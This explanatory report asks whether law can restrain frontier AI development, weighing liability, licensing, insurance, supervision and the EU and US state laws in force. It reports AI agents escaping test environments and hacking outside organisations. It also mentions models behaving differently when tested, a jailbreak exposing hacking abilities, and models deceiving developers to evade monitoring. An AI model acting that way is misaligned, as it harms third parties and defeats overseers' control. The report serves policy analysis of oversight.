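# Can law restrain dangerous AI development, and could AI draft the rules that bind it?

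## What binding law on AI development is and what it would have to do

Binding law on AI development sets rules for what companies and governments may do when they build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with legal consequences for anyone who breaks the rules. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the developers that train them. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws of this kind since 2024. Researchers and politicians have proposed stricter ones, up to international limits on what anyone may build.

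Two questions about binding law on AI development have become hard to separate. The first is whether national or international law can stop or slow the development of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The second is whether AI systems could help write such law, including the rules that govern AI itself.

A shortage of knowledge links the two questions. A rule on how companies build frontier AI may need a good deal of technical detail, and legislatures and agencies have few people who can supply it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, where government pay cannot compete. Governments can ask the industry for advice, but that advice is partly self-interested. Developers also keep much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results undisclosed, according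 to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Regulated firms have better tools than agencies do, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) predicts that advanced AI will widen this gap. An AI system that knows the technology and can draft legal text might help a legislature catch up, but the companies that the law would restrain make the systems best able to help, and the law would govern those systems too.

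### How a frontier model is made, and where law could take hold

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units. A few firms, mainly Nvidia, design these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Thousands of chips are housed in data centres owned by the developer or by a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

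Developers train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In the main stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model's task may be just to predict the next word. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if they continue at that pace, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Developers then refine the network in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. They do not write the model's abilities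 in by hand and cannot always predict which ones will emerge, so almost no company would violate a law that only prohibited intending to build a dangerous model.

The finished model is a file of weights. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper sceptical of legal limits, that anyone who holds such a file can copy it in seconds and send it round the world without moving anything physical. Some developers publish their weights for download, and after that no one can recall them. Timing therefore matters a great deal to a regulator, who has a large, expensive, power-hungry installation to inspect until training ends, but afterwards may have only a copy on a disk.

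In the last stage, deployment, the developer combines the model with other software to make a product such as a chatbot or an agent. An agent is a system that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. The developer may sell the product or keep it for its own staff.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven groups on whom the law could place duties: chip makers, cloud providers, suppliers of data, model developers, the firms that build applications, the platforms that support them, and end users. A few firms dominate the chip supply chain. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. Cloud providers already meter each customer's use and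 can cut a customer off at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes proposals to make them record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for the state. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let companies amass large amounts of compute only if they comply with safety rules.

Rules on chips intervene early, but they are imprecise because the same chip serves medical research and weapons design. They also assume that a dangerous model needs a lot of compute. Rules for developers can be more exact. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) outlines a licensing system modelled on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation, in which a developer would have to make its case for safety before development began. Rules for applications and users can separate good uses from bad ones, but enforcing them means monitoring a vast number of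 users, and by that time the model's weights may already have spread widely.

### The dangers the law is meant to prevent

Separate laws address AI's everyday harms, such as biased hiring software or fake intimate images. Law on frontier development is meant to prevent catastrophes, which could result from misuse, among other causes. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

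The other danger is loss of human control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems at the time were not capable of this. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three other organisations. These incidents fell far short of permanent loss of control, but they happened during testing rather than while customers were using the models.

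The law usually awards compensation after harm occurs, which works badly for catastrophes of either kind. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for a later remedy. A court cannot undo an epidemic, for example, and few defendants could pay for the damage.

### Regulating use and regulating development

A law on AI use governs what people do with a finished system, for example in lending, policing or medical diagnosis. A law on development governs who may train a system, what precautions they must take and who oversees them. Koonin complains that the phrase "regulate AI" blurs the two and makes regulating development seem as feasible as regulating use. Regulation of use is under way and can work within a country's borders. He argues that frontier development goes on in many countries, with published knowledge and chips that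 anyone can buy, so no single jurisdiction can decide which capabilities will exist.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, object to development rules on different grounds. They hold that whether a model's output does harm depends on the context, so safety is not a property of the model. Similarly, whether an electric motor is safe depends on the machine it is part of.

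*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, answers that governments routinely regulate several stages of a product's life at once. It adds that developers can do things users cannot, such as change the training data or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) probably gives the better reply, which is that companies use their most capable systems internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions and more privileges, such as the ability to launch new training runs. American nuclear plants have inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test on people, but most of AI developers' duties begin only when they release something. The argument from context is a good one for fake images, but it is weak for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory, because there is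 then no customer whose use a law could regulate.

A current European case depends on this distinction. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, not an accidental escape. After the summer's break-outs, the European Commission sent questions to both companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers thought the exemption put testing beyond the Act's reach. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations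 but had not opened them.

### Promises, statutes and treaties

Much of what developers do about these dangers began as voluntary commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. The US federal government has also kept to a voluntary approach so far. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share models with federal evaluators and, as Koonin notes, explicitly states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

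Such commitments can change behaviour, but a company can revise them when they become expensive, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Binding law lets regulators demand what companies don't provide voluntarily. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to the EU's AI Office voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests under its new legal powers. A legislature can also make a company's own promises enforceable. California's law on frontier AI lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks its published safety framework.

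Binding law comes in two main forms, statutes and treaties. A statute is a law that a legislature enacts for the people and companies within its jurisdiction, and courts and police enforce it. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. It can cover many countries at once, but it normally applies to a company only after each state has written the duty into its own statutes, and there is no world police force to punish a state that fails to do so. Koonin notes that signatories have repeatedly violated the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Belfield wants to combine the two forms, with domestic regulation of frontier AI alongside AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

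### From text to restraint

A law can restrain dangerous conduct only if it names that conduct, someone can detect and prove a breach, the sanction matters to the offender, and an authority is willing to apply it. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly ask of any AI rule whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations.

A statute might forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence. The law would have to specify how to measure size and whether further training of an old model counts. Someone would then have to notice unlicensed runs. Curl and Rozenshtein consider large runs conspicuous because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, some of which are visible to satellites. Koonin objects that training a model with 70 billion weights on rented machines looks from outside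 just like running a weather forecast. Both can be right, because a frontier run is far larger than Koonin's example. Seeing the building is also easier than knowing what happens inside it. Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem here, since regulators need information about internal systems that they could compel only if they already had oversight of those systems.

Enforcers must then prove the violation they suspect. This may be simple when a company lacks a licence, but very hard when the charge is that its model was dangerous, since researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and some models behave differently when tested. Several firms may also share responsibility for one harm. The penalty must outweigh what the company gained, after accounting for the chance that it escapes punishment. Finally, an agency needs the legal power, staff and political backing to pursue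 a company that its own government may regard as a national asset.

Banking shows what happens when supervisors can't check whether a rule is being followed. Banks must hold capital, a cushion against losses, and riskier banks should hold more of it. Under Basel II, a 2004 international standard that countries wrote into their own rules, large banks could use their own mathematical models to calculate their risk, but had to disclose those models and demonstrate compliance. Supervisors had powers to enforce the rules. But, as *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts, they lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008. The crisis had many other causes, and the United States had barely begun to apply Basel II when it struck, so the example shows only that a bank could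 comply on paper while holding too little capital for its real risks, and that even large fines can't punish a breach nobody detects.

AI regulators may start from a worse position than the bank supervisors did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can cure ordinary secrecy but does not help overseers who cannot understand what they receive, and that this gap widens as AI systems improve while the overseers' capacity stays roughly the same. Today's regulators mostly know enough to discuss AI systems credibly with developers but not enough to build them, and that level of expertise begins to fall short as models advance. If this is right, longer disclosure forms will not fix detection, and regulators may need their own AI just to understand what companies disclose.

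## When a penalty restrains a company

A fine changes a company's behaviour only if breaking the rule costs more than it brings in. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, put this idea into mathematics. He assumed that people break the law when they expect more from the offence than from other uses of their time and money. In its simplest form, the condition for a rule to deter is

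p × f ≥ g

where p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender, f is the sanction in money, and g is what the offender gains by breaking the rule instead of keeping it. Becker's own equations also allow for attitudes to risk. The simple form describes a risk-neutral offender, for whom a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 million is exactly as bad as losing $1 million for certain.

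A hypothetical developer with $50 billion of annual revenue has a new model ready for sale, but the law requires one more month of safety testing. Skipping the tests would gain the company at most a month's revenue, about $4.2 billion, and that much only if it had nothing else to sell. The first two fines in the table resemble the maximums in existing laws, which are 3 per cent of turnover under the EU's AI Act and $1 million per violation in California. The other two show how large a fine would have to be to deter the company.

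| Fine | Expected cost if p = 1 | Expected cost if p = 0.5 | Does it deter a breach worth $4.2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | No |
| One month's revenue ($4.2 billion) | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion | Only if punishment is certain |
| Two months' revenue ($8.3 billion) | $8.3 billion | $4.2 billion | Yes |

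The company earns $1 million in about ten minutes and $1.5 billion in eleven days. A month's revenue greatly overstates the cost of most delays, because customers would keep paying for the older models. If a delay cost only a tenth of the month's sales, about $420 million, the 3 per cent fine would deter the company whenever the chance of punishment was above 28 per cent. The $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

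The example counts revenue rather than profit, so it overstates the gain. It also leaves out the customers or government contracts a company might lose by breaking the law. But a month's lead over a rival could be worth more than a month's sales if it attracts investors or speeds up work on the next model. A regulator may also impose less than the maximum penalty, and appeals can delay payment for years.

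A legislature can try to make up for poor detection with enormous fines, because raising a fine tenfold costs the state almost nothing, while catching ten times as many offenders takes more inspectors and courts. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and punished them harshly. But he also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, so a larger fine can lower the chance of conviction. An AI agency would probably have the same trouble if its only penalty were a ruinous fine on a company of national importance.

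### Why liability after the event fails for catastrophes

No fine or award of damages can take more from a company than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects "judgment-proof" parties, which cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000. Shavell's main example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on making it safe.

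Let x be the company's spending on care, q(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, L the harm, and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + q(x)L. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any harm it causes can lose only its assets, so when y is smaller than L, it minimises x + q(x)y. Each dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on care.

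Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $100 billion, and a precaution costing $1 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average but saves the developer only $500 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer does not take it.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it took less than proper care. Taking the precaution would then free the developer from liability, so it would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion (2 per cent of everything it owns). But a court has to know what proper care is. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nuclear engineers and bankers have widely accepted measures of risk, while nobody agrees on how to measure the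 safety of a frontier model.

Liability also fails when nobody brings the injurer to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and analyse it separately from the injurer's lack of money. After an engineered epidemic, investigators might never learn which model had helped the attackers. In the extreme case, a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to sue and no court to hear the claim, so the expected sanction would be zero however rich the company was.

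All this assumes that companies weigh the odds correctly. Executives may instead treat a 2 per cent risk as zero, particularly if they expect to leave before anything happens or believe that a rival would run the same risk anyway. The threat of damages would then do little to deter them.

Liability is still useful for harms that a developer can pay for. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, and it seems right to handle the two kinds of harm separately.

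### Licences and orders to stop

Licensing lets the law intervene before any harm occurs. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a company would consult the regulator about a planned model, and if the project was at the frontier, the company could begin training only after the regulator had approved a plan for keeping it safe and secure. Licensing can increase both the probability and the size of the penalty in Becker's condition. It is easier to prove that a company lacks a licence than that its model is dangerous, and the sanction can be much larger than a fine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that authorities could respond to egregious violations by revoking a company's licence or shutting it out of the market.

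Licensing delays every frontier project, including the harmless ones, and requires an agency able to review them. The main objection is that the regulator may not know what to ask for. *Certified Safe* itself lists the difficulty of setting conditions that are both attainable and comprehensive, though it considers none of the problems it lists insurmountable. Koonin doubts that formal safety tests before release can work at all, given the breadth of the risks, the many ways people use a model and the speed of change. One reply is that a licence can start with things an inspector can check, such as how the company protects its weights from theft. Those checks help with theft, but an inspector would learn little from them about whether the finished model will misbehave.

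An order to stop or withdraw a model needs no advance approval, and it starts costing the company money on the day it arrives. The United States issued one in June 2026, after researchers found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's new model Fable 5. The jailbreak gave access to the hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5 underneath. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and the company took both offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. If the imaginary developer lost all its sales for eighteen days, it would lose about $2.5 billion, well above the 3 per cent fine.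 Anthropic's order covered only its two newest models, but it was enough to make the company agree to terms within three weeks.

The obvious objection is that officials can use such a power arbitrarily. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the government's national security concerns. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observed that nobody had a neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

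Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a bill under negotiation in the US Senate could let the government block the release of certain models, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published a text and disagreed about who should test the models. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, which would put more of the burden on developers, who have the information.

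Even a well-drafted power to stop a release depends on someone examining the model in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework on this point. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to carry out an evaluation before each release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, developers could therefore release models before it had finished evaluating them, and a later order could not recall published weights.

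### Personal liability and compulsory insurance

Criminal penalties can influence people whose company has too few assets to lose. Shavell notes that someone willing to risk assets may not be willing to risk prison. But trials and prisons are expensive, whereas a fine only transfers money. Courts can also extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which helps if they have money of their own and some control over what the company does.

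Critics can fairly object that no executive can predict everything a model will do, and that the threat of prison might drive careful people out of the jobs where they are most needed. The law could address this by punishing only what a person controls, such as lying to an inspector or signing off a test that never happened. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes a milder version that would require a professional licence for the safety officers who sign off a company's evaluations.

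Compulsory insurance restrains a developer through the premium. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion disaster would have to charge at least $20 billion at a 2 per cent risk, and at least $15 billion if the precaution cut the risk to 1.5 per cent. The developer could then save $5 billion by spending $1 billion on the precaution. It would also have to consider whether the model was worth building at all, which safety rules alone never require.

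The objection is that insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and a fully covered company no longer fears losing its own assets. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company whose care the insurer can't observe takes none. In his example, an electricity company worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for without insurance. Shavell (2004) reaches the same conclusion about when insurance helps and when it does harm in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*.

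Insurers could observe some of an AI company's precautions, such as the security around its model weights, but they have no record of past catastrophes to base prices on. An insurer that could not pay a trillion-dollar claim would itself be judgment-proof. Insurance therefore looks more promising for large accidents than for the worst ones. A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude small companies that could pay for the average harm they cause, and no company has enough assets to pay for the largest harms.

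### Examiners inside the company

Bank supervisors monitor banks continuously rather than waiting for an accident or a product launch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how these supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. Large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At an AI developer, such a team might read logs of a model's reasoning or try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. It would also see how the company uses new models internally, which an inspector who comes only at release would miss.

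*From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The LessWrong essay argues that the right to information matters more than being on site, since regulators can do most of the work remotely. It makes an exception for close study of a model's internals, because a copy of the weights on a government computer would give thieves a second target.

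This kind of supervision is expensive per company, but there are few companies. The essay counts three to six American developers at the frontier, so supervisory teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would need between 45 and 120 people in total. Even if each person earned $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer, 120 people would cost $120 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of the imaginary developer's revenue.

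Koonin objects that banks cannot leave because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer that found its examiners intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights. Thomas's proposal would partly address this by regulating access to customers. Cloud providers and other resellers could offer a foreign model in the United States only if it met the same rules, so a company that moved abroad could escape them only by giving up most of its American business. Determined individuals would still get around the ban. Koonin is also right that American examiners cannot supervise a laboratory that never wanted American customers, but he sees merit in the idea for companies within their reach.

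Banking also shows that examiners can fail. Tarullo (2026) recalls the American bank failures of March 2023, when fear of contagion led the authorities to take extraordinary measures over a weekend. Congress later held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision". AI may be even harder to supervise. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that the system under inspection may be able to read the checklist and plan around it.

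### Expertise and capture

The probability p in Becker's condition combines the chances of detection, proof and enforcement. Suppose examiners notice 80 per cent of violations and can prove 70 per cent of those, and their agency acts on half of the cases it can prove. Then p is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent, just enough for the 3 per cent fine to deter the breach worth $420 million. If the agency became more timid and acted on only a third of those cases, p would fall to 19 per cent and breaking the rule would be profitable, even with the same statute and fine.

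Noticing and proving a violation requires expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Examiners also have far too much information to read, so they depend on the company to select and organise what they see. Employees can always keep a secret by talking in person. The LessWrong essay argues in response that this weakness is worse in every other form of regulation.

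A regulator's willingness to act depends partly on whose side it takes. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the companies it oversees at the public's expense. It can be material, as when officials go easy on a company that may later hire them at a much higher salary. It can also be cultural, as when officials who spend every day with a company's staff, and admire them, come to see things their way. The essay concedes that close supervision makes capture worse, because examiners have wide discretion and use much of it in secret. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the people able to supervise laboratories have often worked for one, or will.

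Banking and nuclear regulators have developed countermeasures. They can move examiners to another company at least every five years, make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, or give two agencies overlapping responsibility. But rotation loses some of the knowledge of a company that a dedicated team is meant to build, and a long wait before the next job will deter the engineers the agency most needs.

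Politics can weaken enforcement even when industry hasn't captured the examiners. Several news outlets interpreted the quick end of the Fable 5 freeze as a response to industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would catch up, but The Next Web stresses that no official has confirmed this. If that interpretation is right, companies have learned that Washington struggles to keep a leading American model off the market for long.

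Thomas would address both pay and politics with a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. His model is FINRA, which does this for American securities dealers. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, he argues, but a private body could pay that much from a levy on computing power. The president could not dismiss its board. To limit capture by industry, independent members would outnumber industry members, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10, and the supervising agency could impose its own rule if the organisation failed to write an adequate one.

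Steele (2026) accepts only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies and argues that they must not replace a broader framework of public rules. The Council on Foreign Relations would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but wants no money from AI companies to influence the standards that define "safe". Keeping company money away from the standards seems the more important safeguard, since a developer that helps to set the standard need not influence the examiner. The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body in 2026, but the plan has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

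## What the laws in force require of frontier developers

The European Union, China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules that apply to frontier developers. These rules mostly require developers to publish information, plan for the worst risks and report accidents. None of them prohibits a company from training a model on the grounds that the model would be too dangerous.

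| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing large-scale risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
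| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
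| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Emergency management agency; attorney general | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Content controls, lawful training data; security assessment and registration for influential services | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

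### Europe's duties and powers

The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever their offices are, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers have heavier duties for the most advanced models, which are those with "systemic risk". The Commission can add a model to this group for reasons such as its many users or its access to tools. Developers of these models must deal with risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

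The EU AI Act does not limit how capable a model can be, but the developer must be able to show that it assessed the risks and took adequate steps against them. Experts including Yoshua Bengio drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must find its own way to show that it complies with the Act.

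Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask for cooperation. The Next Web reported that it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, points out that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a test can each lead to a fine, even if the company has broken no other rule. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is the nearest thing in the Act to a stop order, although the developer could keep training and selling elsewhere.

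These powers do not yet cover models released before 2 August 2025, whose supervision begins only in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). The Act also excludes military uses, as the head of the AI Office acknowledged in remarks reported by Agence Europe. The office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The LessWrong essay on continuous supervision would imply a slightly larger team, at minimum, to supervise the American frontier developers alone.

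It is also uncertain whether the Commission will use its powers against American companies. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

### The first enforcement test

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the summer's break-outs in July 2026. Anthropic's announcement, which Fortune (2026) reported, came two days before the Commission's new powers took effect.

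Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the hacks had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal proceedings in December or wait until January.

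Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes. In their defence, the companies could cite the research exemption. A recital on the EU AI Act site extends that exemption to testing for commercial products, though recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts and create no duties of their own. The companies could also cite the definition of a general-purpose model, which the same site quotes beside the EU AI Act's *Recital 99*. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, and none of the duties apply to it.

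Some of the text also supports the Commission. Recital 97, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence repeats the exclusion for research. A better argument may come from the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, which, as LexisNexis notes, recognise that some of a provider's duties relate to the development stage. That seems sensible, since a company can hardly wait until a model goes on sale to start assessing its risks. But a court need not agree with a document that the Commission wrote.

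Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. It would then end once a company put a model to work for its own staff. If this is right, a company whose agents got out while it was testing a model it already sold or used for its own work would find the exemption hard to invoke. For a model still in development, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in a duty that applied before release. If the Commission lost, work in the laboratory would stay outside the Act until legislators amended it.

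### How the state laws work

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires neither. Legislators had also weakened SB 53 before it passed, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

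California's law relies mainly on a frontier AI framework that each large developer writes for itself. In it, the developer must explain how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026).

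The company therefore largely decides how strict the rule is. It can comply easily by promising little, and it can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In the findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily and identified the problem as inconsistent and insufficient information.

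Still, an enforceable promise gives outsiders something definite to complain about. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) called the case a possible first test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The incident rules worked poorly in their first real test. Mission Local reports that state officials concluded the escape of OpenAI's agents did not trigger SB 53. The law counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hurt nobody.

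New York and Illinois copied that definition and shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but the shorter deadline makes no difference to an event outside the definition. Two other categories might conceivably apply. The first covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the summer's hacks were far too small to qualify. The second covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A repeat of the break-outs would probably go unreported in all three states unless the agents had also deceived the company.

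In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also required yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the legislature agreed to amend it. In March 2026, the legislature removed both the prohibition and the audit requirement before either had taken effect. Hochul's complaint has some merit, because nobody has settled what counts as an unreasonable risk for a frontier model, but the legislature could have defined the term more closely instead of removing the prohibition.

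Under the final law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The requirement resembles a licence but includes no safety test. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement.

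The New York law creates a new office, paid for by the large developers, that can write further rules. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these could include extra reporting requirements, for instance about what happens after an incident. California gave its agencies no such broad power.

From 2028, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement the other two states had dropped. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

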